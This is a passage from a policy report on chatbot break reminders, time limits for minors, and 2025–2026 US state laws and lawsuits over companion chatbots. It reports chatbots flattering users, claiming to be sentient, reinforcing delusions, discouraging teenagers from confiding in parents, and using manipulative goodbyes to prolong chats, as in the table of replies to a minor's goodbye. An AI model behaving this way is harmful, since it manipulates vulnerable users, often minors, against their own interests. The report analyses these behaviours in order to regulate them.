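| Tool | Who gets it | Who sets it | Can the user carry on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's break reminder (August 2025) | Anyone in a long session | OpenAI | Yes, with one tap |
| Claude's quiet hours and break nudge (July 2026) | Users who turn them on | The user | Yes, by dismissing the reminder |
| Character.AI's daily time limit (autumn 2025) | Under-18s | Character.AI | No |
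| Character.AI's end to open-ended chat (November 2025) | Under-18s | Character.AI | No |

OpenAI didn't define a long session when it announced ChatGPT's reminder, though it promised to keep tuning the reminders so that they would "feel natural and helpful". But a reminder that people dismiss without thinking may also feel natural, so a team that tunes for few complaints could end up with one that gets nobody to stop.

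Claude users choose the timing themselves. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) describes a settings page that shows people when they use Claude and what for, and lets them set quiet hours or ask for a nudge after a certain amount of time. At launch the page didn't show how much time a person had spent, which they would need to know to choose a sensible limit, though Anthropic said it would add this soon.

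Quiet-hours reminders reach only people who look for the setting, and they are least effective when those people need them most. Someone who sets quiet hours at noon, after a bad night, can still dismiss the reminder at midnight. If changes to the setting took effect only the next morning, the delay would hold that person to the earlier decision.

Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI, after several lawsuits alleging that it endangered children, imposed a limit of two hours of chat a day on under-18s, lowered it in stages, and ended open-ended chat for them on November 25, 2025. One teenager on Reddit had described 89 hours of screen time in a week. If all of that was in the app, a two-hour daily cap would have cut it to 14 hours, or by 84%. A reminder every three hours, which the teenager could have ignored, would have appeared about four times a day.

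A cap like this works only if the company knows who is under 18. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) described questions about the planned age checks, though child-safety advocates praised the decision. A sudden cut-off can also distress teenagers who rely on a character.

### What pop-ups have achieved elsewhere

Gambling companies have used break messages for longer. *Is "pop-up" messaging in online slot machine gambling effective as a behavioral intervention?* (Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths, 2014) compared 400,000 sessions on an online slot machine before a pop-up message was added with 400,000 sessions afterwards. The message appeared after 1,000 games in a row. Nine times as many players stopped at that point after the message was added, but they were still a small minority.

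Auer and Griffiths (2015) then compared two wordings across 1.6 million sessions in *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up in a real-world setting*. Of the players who saw a plain message, 0.67% stopped. A fuller message, which told players how their behaviour compared with other people's and addressed common false beliefs about winning, roughly doubled that share to 1.39%, but more than 98% still kept playing.

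If ChatGPT's reminder worked as well as the better message, it would end about 1.4% of the long sessions in which it appeared. The true figure could be quite different, because a gambler may be chasing losses, while a chatbot user may be nearly finished and welcome a prompt to stop, or may be in the middle of work and right to ignore it.

TikTok gives teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, after which they can enter a passcode and carry on. In October 2024 NPR reported on internal documents from Kentucky's lawsuit against the company. In TikTok's own tests, the limit reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a fall of 1.4%. The documents also show that the company judged the limit by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". TikTok replied that the lawsuit took outdated documents out of context.

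So a reminder has a success metric of its own. If that metric is good publicity, a reminder can succeed without shortening anyone's evening.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't report whether its reminder works, but the company could find out quickly by withholding the reminder from a random group of users. Suppose 2% of long sessions would end within the next minute without the reminder, and 3% would with it. About 3,800 sessions in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The test should also measure use over the rest of the day, since someone who stops at the reminder may return 20 minutes later.

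### Telling people that the chatbot isn't human

New York passed the first of the state laws discussed here as part of its 2025 budget, and it took effect that November. It requires companion chatbots to have a protocol that detects suicidal thoughts and directs the user to crisis services. They must also notify users that they aren't talking to a human, at least once a day and in chats that last more than three hours. Fines go to a suicide-prevention fund (Gonzalez, 2025, *Senator Kristen Gonzalez's Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget*).

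California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires similar crisis protocols. It also requires chatbots to remind minors that they are talking to an AI and that they should take a break, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). These reminders must appear every three hours. Users who can show that a violation of the law injured them may sue, according to TechInformed's *California passes SB 243, first child safety rules for AI chatbots*.

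Three hours is a high threshold for the notice. The heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged 28 minutes a day, and Character.AI's chief executive put the average for its users at 80 minutes. Mainly outliers will therefore see the notice, such as the participants in the diary study by Vecchione and colleagues whose sessions ran to four hours, and they would have seen it once in that time.

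A notice that the chatbot isn't human also differs from a suggestion to stop. It corrects a false belief that most people who use a companion app don't hold. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* that people can become attached to a companion while knowing it isn't human. For a lonely person, the notice may only point to what the companion can't give them, and make them feel more alone. This argument comes from research on attachment, not from a trial of the notices, but it is a good reason to run a trial before more states copy the rule.

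People in delusional spirals are the most likely to need the correction. But if a chatbot claims to be sentient as often as in the logs Moore and colleagues collected, a user who gets 100 replies might see one official notice and about 20 statements that contradict it. Stopping those statements would help more than adding notices, and New York's newer law tries to stop them for minors.

### From reminders to limits and bans

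The laws of 2026 require more than notices. The table shows the status, as of early December 2026, of the measures most directly related to how long people talk.

| Measure | Status | What it does about long use |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 companion law | In force since November 5, 2025 | Not-human notice daily and in chats over three hours |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Break and AI reminders for minors |
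| California's SB 1119 | Signed September 10, 2026 | Time limits for minors |
| New York's S9051B | Signed October 28, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Bans 12 kinds of chatbot behaviour with minors |
| Addictive Design Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026; not law | Penalties for features that include chats over two hours |

California named SB 1119 Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could face legal liability. OpenAI supported the law, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*.

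That support is understandable, because a law also binds a company's rivals. Meta did something similar in August 2026, when it agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram and quickly urged its competitors to adopt them.

SB 1119 may also change what adults see. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Some companies could find it simpler to give adults those protections than to check ages.

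U.S. Representative Becca Balint's Addictive Design Act would fine companies up to $5,000 for each minor affected by features it treats as addictive. According to IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026), these include typing bubbles, avatars, the use of personal details from earlier conversations, and letting a conversation last more than two hours. They also include making people pay or engage further to continue a conversation. That would cover an app like BIMOBIMO, which charges users who run out of free messages.

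The two-hour threshold applies to each conversation, not to the whole day as Character.AI's limit did, so a teenager could talk for an hour and fifty minutes, start a new chat and do the same again. Starting a new chat might restore safeguards that weaken in long conversations, but it wouldn't help the teenager get more sleep.

The GUARD Act, another federal bill, would ban AI companions for under-18s. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in April 2026. The CHATBOT Act, also a federal bill, would instead have parents set time limits for children under 13 through family accounts.

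In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures on human-like AI services that address leaving more directly than any of the American measures in the table. The draft called for a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. It also required companion services to offer an easy way out, forbade them to obstruct users who wanted to leave, and required them to stop promptly when a user asked to exit by pressing a button or typing a keyword.

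### What New York's new law would catch

S9051B, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), covers far more than companion apps. It defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. ChatGPT fits that definition. The exemptions, for uses such as customer service and research assistance, apply only if the chatbot can't respond on other topics.

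For minors, the law sets no time limit, but it bars a chatbot from suggesting that it is alive or has human emotions, implying a personal relationship with the user, or making emotional appeals. It also bars flattery, encouragement to keep conversations secret, and outputs that optimise engagement in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails.

The manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues studied are a useful test of this list. The conclusions below are based on a plain reading of the text, which a court might interpret differently.

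| Reply to a minor's goodbye | Banned? |
|---|---|
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | Yes, as an emotional appeal that implies a relationship |
| The chatbot describes grabbing the user's arm | Probably, because it suggests a living person |
| "You're leaving already?" | Unclear |
| "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | Unclear |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | Probably not |

The law therefore covers the cruder replies but may not cover the teaser, which works best at keeping people talking. The engagement clause is the most likely to cover the teaser, but it applies only if the reply also overrides a safety guardrail, so it wouldn't apply to a company that has no guardrail about goodbyes. Adopting one could increase a company's legal exposure.

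Some other clauses could work against safety. The chatbot may not use anything personal, or anything about a minor's health, that it learned more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. This would stop a romantic persona from building on months of confidences. But if a girl writes on Monday that she wants to die, the chatbot apparently can't take that into account on Tuesday. Another clause bars it from raising her feelings unprompted, so it couldn't ask how she was either. A narrow exception for signs of danger would fix this, and the attorney general, who can issue regulations, may be able to clarify the law.

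The penalties are large compared with the revenue from these users. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, about what Character.AI earns in a year from nearly 17,000 users at an estimated $1.50 each. The attorney general can also seek the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. That could include a reward model trained on such conversations, which would make this one of the few legal remedies that apply to the reward itself.

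### What the states allege about engagement

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts under consumer-protection laws. They also allege that the company created a public nuisance (Stanciuc, 2026, *'OpenAI is hurting kids'*). No court has ruled on these claims.

OpenAI is accused of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, which allegedly led people to trust it and spend more time with it. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) adds the allegation that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and in some cases encouraged users to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with parents, friends or the authorities.

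The states want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. OpenAI responded by citing its protections for young users, including parental controls and break reminders. A company that relies on break reminders as a defence should be able to show how many people take a break when reminded.

Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that the states' allegations may all concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states answer that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of its protections didn't work as intended.

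Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that minors became addicted to a tool that "feigns human compassion". It also alleges that ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI switched on by default, let ChatGPT reinforce whatever people had told it, drawing them "further and further into engagement" and simulating a personal connection.

Some of these claims would be easier for a state to prove than others. Anyone can check that memory was on by default, but the claim that OpenAI built the feature to prolong use is an inference. Memory also has an obvious benign purpose, which is to save people from repeating themselves. Florida states that it has personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and alleges everything else "upon information and belief".

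A state may not need to prove the purpose, though, because consumer-protection cases often depend on whether a company misled the public. If internal documents contradicted OpenAI's January 2026 statement that it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, they would be evidence of deception, whatever the effect on users' health.

Such cases can change products without a verdict. Meta agreed to its August measures as part of an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenage social media addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state. A settlement of that size gives other companies a reason to act early, but it doesn't show how a court would have ruled on the design.

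### The case against these laws

The most common objection is that the terms are vague. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council, which lobbies for employers in New York, calls the engagement clause "vague and circular" because nobody can tell a helpful answer from optimised engagement. It also points out that a tutor's "I think you did a great job on that answer" would count as a personal opinion.

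Both complaints still apply to the law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed. Others don't, because the council was writing about an earlier version. That version banned first-person words such as "I" and let individuals sue for punitive damages, and the signed text does neither.

CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, complained in June about wording that banned putting flattery ahead of the user's safety. The signed law is broader and bans flattery outright, so a chatbot could break it by overpraising a poem. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, raised a similar concern in an interview for Levy (2026), *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, questioning "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins."

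In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the technology think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) argues that government time limits override parents and that children can get round them by opening more accounts or borrowing someone else's. CCIA warns that strict rules could push minors towards foreign or underground AI companions. Some will certainly do this, but a limit can still help if most teenagers accept it, and a company could measure how many do.

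Ambrose would rather have companies give parents good controls. Parents know their children better than a legislature does, and a family can allow an extra hour for homework. But controls depend on a parent having time to set them, and a teenager who confides in a chatbot because home is difficult may not have such a parent.

Caps may also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects access to speech, and Ambrose expects lawsuits on that ground. A break reminder that the user can dismiss is easier to defend because it blocks nothing. Ambrose opposes mandatory reminders too, and thinks chatbot companies should be free to choose whether and when to show them, as streaming services are. The report compares warning labels to the cookie banners that people click away unread. The gambling and TikTok figures support that comparison, but they are as much an argument for stronger measures as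 for none.

ITIF's argument about harm is partly right. Ambrose objects to calling chatbot use an addiction and says that research doesn't show harm on the scale of tobacco, and the average effects measured so far are small. But those averages are weak evidence about rare disasters, and a rule that lets people leave when they say goodbye can be justified without showing that they are addicted.

The report's defence of sycophancy is less convincing. Ambrose cites a study in *Science* that found users prefer sycophantic models even when the models give bad advice, and takes this as a reason not to ban the behaviour. But user preference also led OpenAI to release the GPT-4o update that it withdrew within days.

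Privacy is a more serious concern. New York bars operators from providing the listed features without first checking that the user isn't a minor, so adults who want a companion that expresses affection will have to prove their age. To limit the intrusion, the law requires operators to offer more than one method, including at least one that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. Companies must also delete the information immediately after the check, with limited exceptions.

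The Business Council and CCIA also asked lawmakers to see how the 2025 law worked before passing another. They had a point, because the law had been in force for only about half a year. New York has moved from notices to bans before finding out whether the notices had any effect.

### Can outsiders prove that a chatbot optimises engagement?

Outsiders see only a chatbot's replies, which are weak evidence of what the company optimised for. An investigator relying only on the audit of goodbyes would have suspected PolyBuzz long before Chai, even though Chai had published a paper on choosing replies that keep users writing.

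Companies sometimes say that they optimise for engagement, as Meta did about its AI characters. Under New York's new clause, a statement like that might be enough to prove the first half of the state's case. The state would still have to show that particular outputs put engagement ahead of a safety guardrail. One way to show this would be to retrain the model without the engagement signal and compare the two versions' replies to the same messages, but only the company could do that.

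Otherwise, the evidence is in internal documents, as it was with TikTok. New York and California are leading a multistate investigation of OpenAI. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users* reports that New York has subpoenaed the company for documents on user engagement and retention. OpenAI has said it is cooperating.

If investigators ask whether OpenAI rewarded its models for session length, the truthful answer may be no, even if return rates helped it decide which version to release. They should therefore request the A/B test results that managers saw before each release, any objections from staff, and the reasons for the final choice.

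Some proposals would impose a broader duty that doesn't depend on what a chatbot is optimised for. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* describes a duty of loyalty that would bar chatbots from creating emotional dependence. This duty would cover tactics that no legislature has listed, but courts would still have to decide whether the chatbot had caused a user's dependence.

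Rules about behaviour are easier to enforce than rules about purpose. China's draft had both types. It prohibited companies from making addiction a design goal, which again requires proof of purpose, but it also required a service to stop when the user asks to leave. An investigator can test the second rule by asking to leave and reading the reply. About 200 test goodbyes on each of two versions would usually be enough to detect a rise in manipulative replies from 31% to 45%.

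Investigators could use the same method to check compliance with parts of New York's law. On a plain reading, an operator breaks the law if its chatbot makes an emotional appeal to any user in the state whose age the operator hasn't checked. Even an adult in Albany could therefore run the test by opening an account, saying good night to the chatbot and saving its reply.
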